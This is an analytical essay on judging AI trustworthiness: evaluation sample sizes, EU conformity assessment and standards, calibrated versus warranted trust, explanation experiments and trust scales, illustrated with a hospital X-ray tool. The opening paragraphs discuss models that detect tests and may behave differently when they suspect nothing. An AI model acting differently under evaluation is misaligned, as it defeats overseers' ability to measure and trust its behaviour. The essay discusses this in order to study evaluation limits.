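The sample-size formula assumes that test cases represent ordinary use, but cases in which the model suspects a test may not. Suppose a model breaks no rules in 3,000 test tasks, which seems to support a rule-breaking rate below 0.1 per cent. If it suspected a test in 2,700 of them, only the other 300 clearly show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they support only a rate below about 1 per cent. Even this limit may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the tasks that raised no suspicion may have been the least tempting.

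Testers can run the same task with and without clues that it is a test and compare the results, or they can build tests from records of real work. Both methods help, but testers can remove only the clues they have noticed. Monitoring the model in real use avoids this problem, but it may detect a violation only after the harm has occurred.

Another approach is to rely less on the model's good behaviour. Alglave imagines a grandmother who renews her passport through an AI agent. The software around the model could limit what the agent sees, check the application against the official requirements before sending it, and hand the case to a person if something fails. A tester can examine these limits directly, and they should hold whether or not the model detects a test. But they must be enforceable from outside the model because, as Alglave notes, language models can disregard their instructions.

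### Who supplies the evidence

A supplier knows its own tool best and can run the most tests, but it also decides which results to show. The hospital can check the supplier's account with little effort by running the tool on scans from its own archive that the supplier has never had. This test measures the miss rate but doesn't show how the supplier handles complaints or protects its software.

Outside auditors can gather this evidence if the company gives them access to its staff and records. Without an agreed standard, auditors can still find faults, but buyers can't easily compare one company's clean report with another's.

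A certifier checks a system or a company against a published standard. This makes results easier to compare, but the certificate covers only what is in the standard. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists certifying general-purpose AI as an emerging difficulty, probably in part because a general-purpose system has no single context of use that a certifier could specify.

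Auditors and certifiers have their own interests too. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) examined the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which gave the job of checking high-risk systems to independent organisations called "notified bodies". The proposal required them to be impartial, but they would charge fees, and developers seemed free to choose among them. A notified body that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, especially if a few large companies provide most of the work. Regulators could reduce this incentive by assigning the notified body themselves, although they would need enough qualified bodies.

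| Who supplies the evidence | What they can show best | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the tool works, and results from many tests | It chooses what to disclose |
| Hospital | How the tool performs on its own patients | It sees few cases of rare problems |
| Outside auditor | Whether the supplier's records and controls match its claims | The supplier usually pays and controls access |
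| Certifier or notified body | Whether the tool or supplier meets a published standard | The standard may leave out what the buyer needs to know |

### What EU conformity assessment covers

In the EU, a provider has to show that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements, which is called conformity assessment. The system then carries the CE mark, but this doesn't always mean that an outsider has examined it. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes clear that a product containing high-risk AI doesn't automatically have to go to a notified body (an independent assessor). Where the law for that type of product allows it, the provider can follow harmonised standards instead. A hospital that sees the mark on an X-ray tool should therefore ask who assessed it.

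The first of these standards for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the EU's Official Journal published the decision that refers to it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The standard covers the provider's quality management system, which is its procedures for governing, documenting and controlling a system throughout its life. A provider that follows it has good evidence of orderly work and some evidence of accountability. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but it applies to every sector, so it can't set a miss rate for urgent X-rays. A provider could also follow it faithfully and still produce a mediocre tool.

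The planned standard on trustworthiness, prEN 18229, covers the attributes more directly but isn't finished. The draft of its first part, on logging, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027, according to the listing for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Germany's standards body invited comments on the part about human oversight until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A separate standard on managing risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was also a draft in May. A supplier that follows a draft doesn't get the legal presumption of compliance.

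According to the 2026 amendment, late standards are among the reasons compliance has been more burdensome than lawmakers expected. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut in which a draft that gets a positive response can skip the formal vote. Comments on the draft are then not addressed until the next version, so the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

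The logging draft shows how specific such a standard can be. Its definition of traceability requires enough logs to verify that the system was working as the version on the market should, within its intended purpose. It defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't happen, which would cover a flag the X-ray tool failed to raise, although the hospital would still have to find those misses itself. Where harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm. A log kept for seven days would be useless if a patient with a missed collapsed lung turned up at another hospital two weeks later.

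### Whether acceptable risk is enough

According to a note in the logging draft, product-safety standards understand safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, whereas the draft uses the word to mean protection from harm. Laux and colleagues see a similar gap in the AI Act as a whole. They object that it treats a system as trustworthy once experts judge its risks acceptable.

Their case starts from the wording of the 2021 proposal, which promised "a high level of trustworthiness" through conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The proposal also required any risks remaining after safeguards to be acceptable, so a system that passes would count as trustworthy because somebody has accepted its risks.

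Laux and colleagues see several problems with this. How much risk people should accept is partly a moral question, yet the proposal left it mostly to developers, who want to sell their systems. It gave no defined role to people affected by a system's decisions, such as the patients in the X-ray queue. It also drew a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable risk before a system went into use. Laux and colleagues argue that trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time through controls, communication and accountability, so a label awarded before the sale isn't enough. They were writing about AI in public services, where people often can't choose another provider, but patients in an emergency department also have little choice.

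Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, reject the charge of conflation. They read the Act as using acceptable risk to bring AI systems into line with regulation, within a wider set of institutions that give people grounds for trust. The CE mark is then a proxy for trustworthiness that people can use because they can't investigate every system themselves. Regulators oversee the process behind the mark, member states set penalties, and an advisory forum includes civil society. The Act also requires providers to manage risk as "a continuous iterative process" throughout a high-risk system's life.

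This reply largely answers the complaint that systems are judged only once under the Act, but it does less to answer the complaint about who judges them. An advisory forum can comment on general policy, but it doesn't decide whether 20 missed emergencies in 1,000 are acceptable for a particular X-ray tool. Relying on proxies also means accepting part of the objection, because a proxy is useful only as far as it matches what it stands for. Ho and Caals don't expect the standard proxies to be adequate for systems still in real-world trials.

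A system can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy. Suppose the X-ray tool misses half of all urgent scans, but the hospital has enough radiologists to read every scan within ten minutes. The risk to patients may be acceptable, but nobody should call the tool trustworthy for sorting emergencies. If the hospital then cuts its staff because the tool has a CE mark, the risk will rise sharply even though the tool has not changed.

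But any definition of trustworthiness involves judgements about acceptable risk, such as the hospital's own limit of 2 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest when it is about who makes that judgement and whether the label hides it. The hospital can keep the evidence separate from the judgement by recording the miss rate that the evidence supports next to the limit, along with who set the limit and why.

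## Comparing users' trust with the system's trustworthiness

Suppose the X-ray tool passes every test in the hospital's assurance case, but only 40 per cent of the radiologists say they would depend on it. At another hospital, 90 per cent of radiologists say they would depend on a tool that misses one emergency in ten. Either mistake can harm patients, because radiologists who trust a good tool too little may ignore its correct flags, and those who trust a poor tool too much may stop looking for emergencies it misses.

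Both mistakes are common. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes research on "automation bias", in which people at first overestimate a system, and on "algorithm aversion", in which people underestimate a system after seeing it fail. The same radiologist could make both mistakes within a week, even though the tool hadn't changed.

### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

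Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues point out that researchers use "calibrated" in several ways. Some mean that a person judges the system accurately, some mean that the person's trust matches a feature of the system such as its accuracy, and others mean that the person accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Matching trust to accuracy is hard to interpret because nobody can say how much trust 90 per cent accuracy warrants.

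Judging a system accurately and accepting the right outputs are clearer goals, but a person can achieve one without the other. Suppose a language model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Someone who gives every answer a 70 per cent chance of being right has judged the model's overall accuracy correctly, but still does not know which 30 answers to reject.

When errors are rare, people may not learn even a system's average error rate from experience. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 urgent scans a year. A tool that misses 2 per cent of them has a 36 per cent chance of missing none, and a tool that misses 4 per cent, twice the hospital's limit, still has a 13 per cent chance. After a year without a miss, the radiologist has therefore learned little about which kind of tool the hospital has. To calibrate their trust, radiologists need the hospital's test results as well as their own experience.

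Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. A radiologist who trusts an excellent tool only because a famous company makes it has the right amount of trust, but would trust the tool just as much if an update made it worse. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test for this by changing the system's trustworthiness and checking whether people's trust changes too.

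In an invented experiment, a hospital gives four groups of radiologists different versions of the tool for three months, using old scans so that no patient is at risk:

| Radiologists willing to depend on the tool (invented) | Plain screen | Polished screen |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misses 2% of urgent scans | 60% | 80% |
| Tool misses 10% of urgent scans | 55% | 75% |

Trust falls by only 5 percentage points when the tool misses five times as many emergencies, but rises by 20 when its interface looks more polished. Most of this trust is therefore unwarranted, even among the radiologists who happened to get the tool that misses fewer emergencies.

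The test is fair only if people can find out, directly or through others, that the system has changed. A radiologist who never reads a test report but trusts the hospital's safety board can still have warranted trust in a tool, as long as the board would withdraw its approval if the tool got worse and the radiologist would hear about it. Jacovi and colleagues also want people to state which commitment the trust concerns, since someone could have good reason to trust a tool's accuracy but no reason to trust its privacy.

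Higher trust can be justified even when a system's performance hasn't improved. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model chooses between two answers and is right half the time. An explanation then shows that the model is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others. Its accuracy is still 50 per cent, but a user now has good reason to trust it on the cases it handles well. An explanation of the X-ray tool could help in the same way if it showed radiologists that the tool does badly on patients who are lying down.

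### How people infer trustworthiness from cues

People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as test results, the look of a screen or a colleague's opinion. Schlicker and colleagues base their model of this process on psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another's personalities, for example by deciding that a talkative person in colourful clothes must be an extravert. An accurate judgement needs cues that are relevant and available, and a person who notices them and gives them the right weight. The process can fail at any of these points:

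| What has to go right | How it could go wrong for the X-ray tool (invented) |
|---|---|
| The cue is relevant | Radiologists judge the tool by its polished screen, which has no connection with its miss rate. |
| The cue is available | The supplier publishes the overall miss rate but not the rate for patients over 80. |
| The person notices the cue | The supplier prints the rate for patients over 80 on page 60 of the manual, and nobody on the night shift reads that far. |
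| The person gives the cue the right weight | A radiologist sees the tool miss a collapsed lung on its first day, and this counts for more than a test on 1,000 scans. |

Experiments provide evidence of some of these failures. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than large-scale test results did, and in which early errors damaged a system's reputation more than later ones. Making a system seem human can also increase trust, but designers can do this regardless of how good the system is.

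The model is useful mainly because each failure needs a different remedy. Training radiologists to interpret miss rates won't help if the supplier withholds those rates, nor will publishing more figures if nobody reads the manual. The model also distinguishes accurate trust from justified trust. If new scanners have made the tool less accurate and nobody has told the radiologists, their trust is mistaken but reasonable. The fault lies with whoever should have told them, so the hospital shouldn't respond by sending them on a course about calibrated trust.

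Many cues come from other people, who each decide what to pass on. A designer might report the tool's accuracy to a certifier, who awards a label that a manager praises in a speech to the radiologists. If the designer reports only the overall accuracy, the radiologists can't learn from the label that the tool does worse with older patients. Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who see a "trustworthy AI" label may assume it covers whatever matters to them and look no further. A label that stated the commitment, such as "misses at most 2% of urgent adult scans", would be less likely to mislead. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest an expiry date for some cues, which would suit a miss rate measured on scanners that the hospital plans to replace.

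People who judge a system alike may still treat it differently. In this model, people vary in how much evidence they need before they will depend on something, and they also weigh the risks and benefits of each situation. Two radiologists might agree that the tool misses 2 per cent of emergencies, yet only one trusts it. After a train crash, even that radiologist might set the tool aside and read every scan in order of arrival.

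### Experiments on explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model from its explanations. Their 301 participants, all in the United States, read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible responses.

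In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations from three models. GPT-3.5 had answered 55 per cent of its multiple-choice questions correctly and PaLM 2 50 per cent, while GPT-4o had answered 63 per cent of its trivia questions correctly. Participants tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers spread the questions across the range of the models' confidence, including many on which confidence was low, so someone used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better answers.

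The second experiment, with another 179 people, is more convincing because it varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when those answers were no more accurate. This additional trust fails Jacovi and colleagues' test because it came from the length of the text rather than the quality of the answer.

In the same experiment, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence, with doubtful language for doubtful answers. The answers were no more accurate, but a model that expresses doubt when it should is arguably more trustworthy than one that always sounds sure, so this change improved the system as well as people's judgement of it.

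Honest wording can help users only as far as the model's confidence is informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well confidence separates models' right answers from their wrong ones on factual questions. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results from recent studies mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5 per cent. Users who relied on that model's confidence to decide which answers to accept would have to reject just as many correct answers to reach the same error rate.

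Explanations don't reliably help people judge when to rely on AI advice, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. It lists explanations that show similar examples, or the features behind a recommendation, as having no effect on whether people relied on the advice at the right times. Researchers have also often found that explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. Designs that made people think before accepting advice, or offered them a second opinion, worked better.

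Showing people the AI's uncertainty is also among the methods that had no effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who measured what people believed about an answer, not whether they relied on advice when making decisions. The findings may not apply to radiologists, because in 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or online workers, and in seven the researchers only simulated the AI.

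### Questionnaires and measures of reliance

Questionnaires record what people say about their trust, and measures of reliance record what they do with a system's output. Neither necessarily shows whether people rely on the system when they should.

In a hypothetical exercise, two radiologists each judge 200 scans, see an AI tool's answers and can then change their own. Before any changes, each radiologist and the tool are both right on 160 scans and both wrong on 10. Only the tool is right on 20 scans, and only the radiologist is right on the other 10. Radiologist A always switches to the tool's answer. Radiologist B switches on 16 of the 20 scans where only the tool is right, and on 2 of the 10 where only the radiologist is right.

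| Measure (invented figures) | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool, from a questionnaire | 8 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
| Final answers that agree with the tool | 100% | 94% |
| Final answers that are correct | 90% | 92% |
| Switches when only the tool is right | 100% | 80% |
| Keeps own answer when only the radiologist is right | 0% | 80% |

The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the radiologists. Their accuracy is also similar, because both already agreed with the tool on 170 of the scans. The important difference, shown in the bottom row, is that A never catches the tool's mistakes. If an update made the tool worse, A would copy the extra errors.

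Raees and Papangelis found that the accuracy of final decisions was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. About ten used measures like those in the last two rows, which researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis conclude that expressions of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Relative reliance is harder to measure in the hospital than in an experiment, because the measurement requires people to make their own decision before they see the AI's advice, and the X-ray tool sorts the queue before any radiologist reads a scan. The hospital could run the two-step exercise during training. In daily work, it could count how often radiologists open an unflagged scan early, and how many of those scans turn out to be urgent.

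Questionnaires are still the natural way to measure perception. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues developed one for large language models (LLMs) called the PT-LLM-8. Its eight statements begin "I trust my primary LLM will" and cover qualities such as accuracy, privacy, fairness and safety. The researchers asked 752 frequent or dependent users in the United Kingdom to rate each statement from 0 to 10. The statement about performing well across topics had the highest average rating, 7.9, and the one about handling personal data securely had the lowest, 5.9.

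The eight ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers treat them as signs of a single overall judgement. People who rated their model highly for accuracy also tended to rate it highly for data security, with a correlation of 0.66. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, privacy was only weakly related to most other scores. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first compares people and the second compares models. But few users can find out how a company stores their data, so their ratings of privacy may largely reflect what they think of the model in general.

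Yankouskaya and colleagues took most of their topics from TrustLLM, the benchmark that names transparency and accountability but doesn't score them. Their scale scores both, with averages of 7.3 for clear explanations and 7.2 for using feedback to correct errors. These scores come from users, which limits how well they can fill the gap in the benchmark. A user can tell whether an explanation is clear but usually not whether it is faithful, and can't see what the company does with feedback.

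The researchers also wanted to measure people's judgement of a system separately from their willingness to rely on it, but every statement in the scale begins with "I trust", which mixes the two. Schlicker and colleagues similarly criticise an older, widely used scale for combining statements about trust, trustworthiness and familiarity. To check that the PT-LLM-8 worked, Yankouskaya and colleagues compared people's scores with their personalities and habits, but not with the performance of the models they used, so a high score shows only that someone thinks well of a model.

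### What public trust figures measure

Surveys of the public have the same limits, and their scores also depend on who answers. In the British sample, people who found their model helpful in their personal lives gave it higher scores, as did people with agreeable personalities. Those who used voice as well as text scored their model about 8 points higher, out of 80, than those who only typed. Speech may make a model seem more trustworthy, or people who already like a model may be more willing to talk to it.

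Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Suppose 70 per cent of adults in one country and 40 per cent in another say they trust AI, and most of them have the same assistant in mind. The gap may reflect differences in how much they trust their governments, what they have read about AI, or what the word for "trust" means in their language. Part of it could also be warranted, if the assistant makes more mistakes in the second country's language. Finding out would require testing the assistant in both languages.

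The figures are useful to a government that wants to know whether patients would accept AI in clinics, but they don't show whether that AI is safe.

### Whether perceptions belong in the definition

Some researchers give users' perceptions a larger role. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for NIST, argued that it is the user who "ultimately places their trust in the system". (NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023.) They expressed the user's trust as a product:

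trust = user's tendency to trust × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

The last term combines nine characteristics, including accuracy, safety and explainability. The formula weights each one by how much it matters to the user and divides its measured value by the risk of the situation, on a scale from 1 to 10. Before weighting, an accuracy of 90 per cent therefore contributes 0.9 / 10 = 0.09 for a doctor in a critical care unit and 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 for a student choosing music. Stanton and Jensen offer the formula only as an illustration, and it needs more work. At the doctor's level of risk, even a system with perfect scores on all nine characteristics couldn't get more than 0.1, so the doctor would almost certainly not trust it.

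They mainly argue that meeting technical requirements won't ensure that people use AI widely, which is surely right. They also treat the technical characteristics as necessary for trust and distinct from the user's perception of them. At one point they write that trustworthiness "is perceived by the trustor", but there they are defining *perceived* trustworthiness. A person's decision about whether to use a system doesn't change its technical characteristics.

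Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, put perceptions into the definition itself. They argue that trustworthiness is a relation between a system and an observer, who attributes it to the system when the system meets expectations. Their formula is:

T = 1 / (1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|)

Here Tᵢ is intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of the qualities needed for the task that the system actually has, and Tₚ is perceived trustworthiness. If both run from 0 to 1, the extreme cases are:

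| Invented case | Tᵢ | Tₚ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| An excellent tool that everyone trusts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A useless tool that nobody trusts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An excellent tool that nobody trusts | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A useless tool that everyone trusts | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula's one merit is that a supplier can't improve its score by making people overestimate its tool. If Tᵢ is 0.6 and an advertising campaign raises Tₚ from 0.6 to 0.9, T falls from 1 to about 0.77. But the score would fall by the same amount if the supplier improved the tool itself from 0.6 to 0.9 before users noticed. A useless tool also gets the maximum score if users recognise that it is useless. The formula measures how well perception matches reality, so a hospital could use it to study calibration, but not to choose a tool.

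Bisconti and colleagues object to drawing a sharp line between intrinsic and perceived qualities. They rightly point out that developers choose which qualities to build in, so human judgement affects the intrinsic side too. The hospital's limit of 2 per cent, for example, was a human choice. Once people have set the limit, however, their opinion of the tool doesn't affect whether it stays within that limit.

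Schlicker and colleagues take a position in between. They separate a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy people perceive it to be, but make actual trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. Suppose a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both want a tool that detects skin cancer with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A tool that achieves 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin is trustworthy for the first person but not for the second. This fits a definition that specifies whom the system is for.

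This view also implies that people can make a system more trustworthy by lowering their standards, which is harder to accept. A hospital's tool would become more trustworthy simply because staff had grown used to missed emergencies. Written commitments make standards harder to lower, because someone would have to propose a weaker limit openly and defend it to the patients.

Users' perceptions have a place in testing. If the tool marks only the region that led it to flag a scan, but most trained radiologists think an unmarked lung is healthy, the display has a fault, much as a medicine's label has a fault if most patients misread the dose. The hospital can test for this by asking radiologists what the marks mean and checking their answers against the actual meaning. Users' beliefs affect the result, but their opinion of the tool doesn't determine whether it passes.

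So users do decide whether to adopt a system, and their misunderstandings can reveal faults in it, but their trust doesn't make it trustworthy.

### What users can tell a hospital

Designers may not know what users are counting on a system to do, but users do. If patients say they assumed that a doctor looks at every X-ray within an hour, the hospital has to meet that expectation or correct it. The hospital should also ask patients to be specific about what they expect. Schlicker and colleagues describe two people who agree that a system should be fair, without realising that one means treating everyone equally and the other means giving more to those who contribute more. Similarly, one patient might want the same miss rate for every age group while another wants the lowest possible rate overall, and the hospital would not discover this disagreement from a survey question about "fairness".

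Users also notice harms that nobody thought to test for. A nurse might report that patients panic when they see the word "urgent" on a screen, or a radiologist might find that flags pile up at shift changes. Such reports can't establish how often a problem occurs, because people report only what they notice and have time to write down, but a single credible report is enough reason to start counting cases.

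Radiologists can best judge whether an explanation fails to help them. If they can't tell which part of the image a mark refers to, the mark is no use to them, however faithful it is. When they say an explanation helps, the hospital should check, because longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident without good reason. The hospital could show radiologists 100 flagged scans, 20 of them flagged by mistake, with and without the marks. If the marks work, radiologists should reject more of the 20 false flags when they see the marks, without rejecting more of the 80 correct ones.
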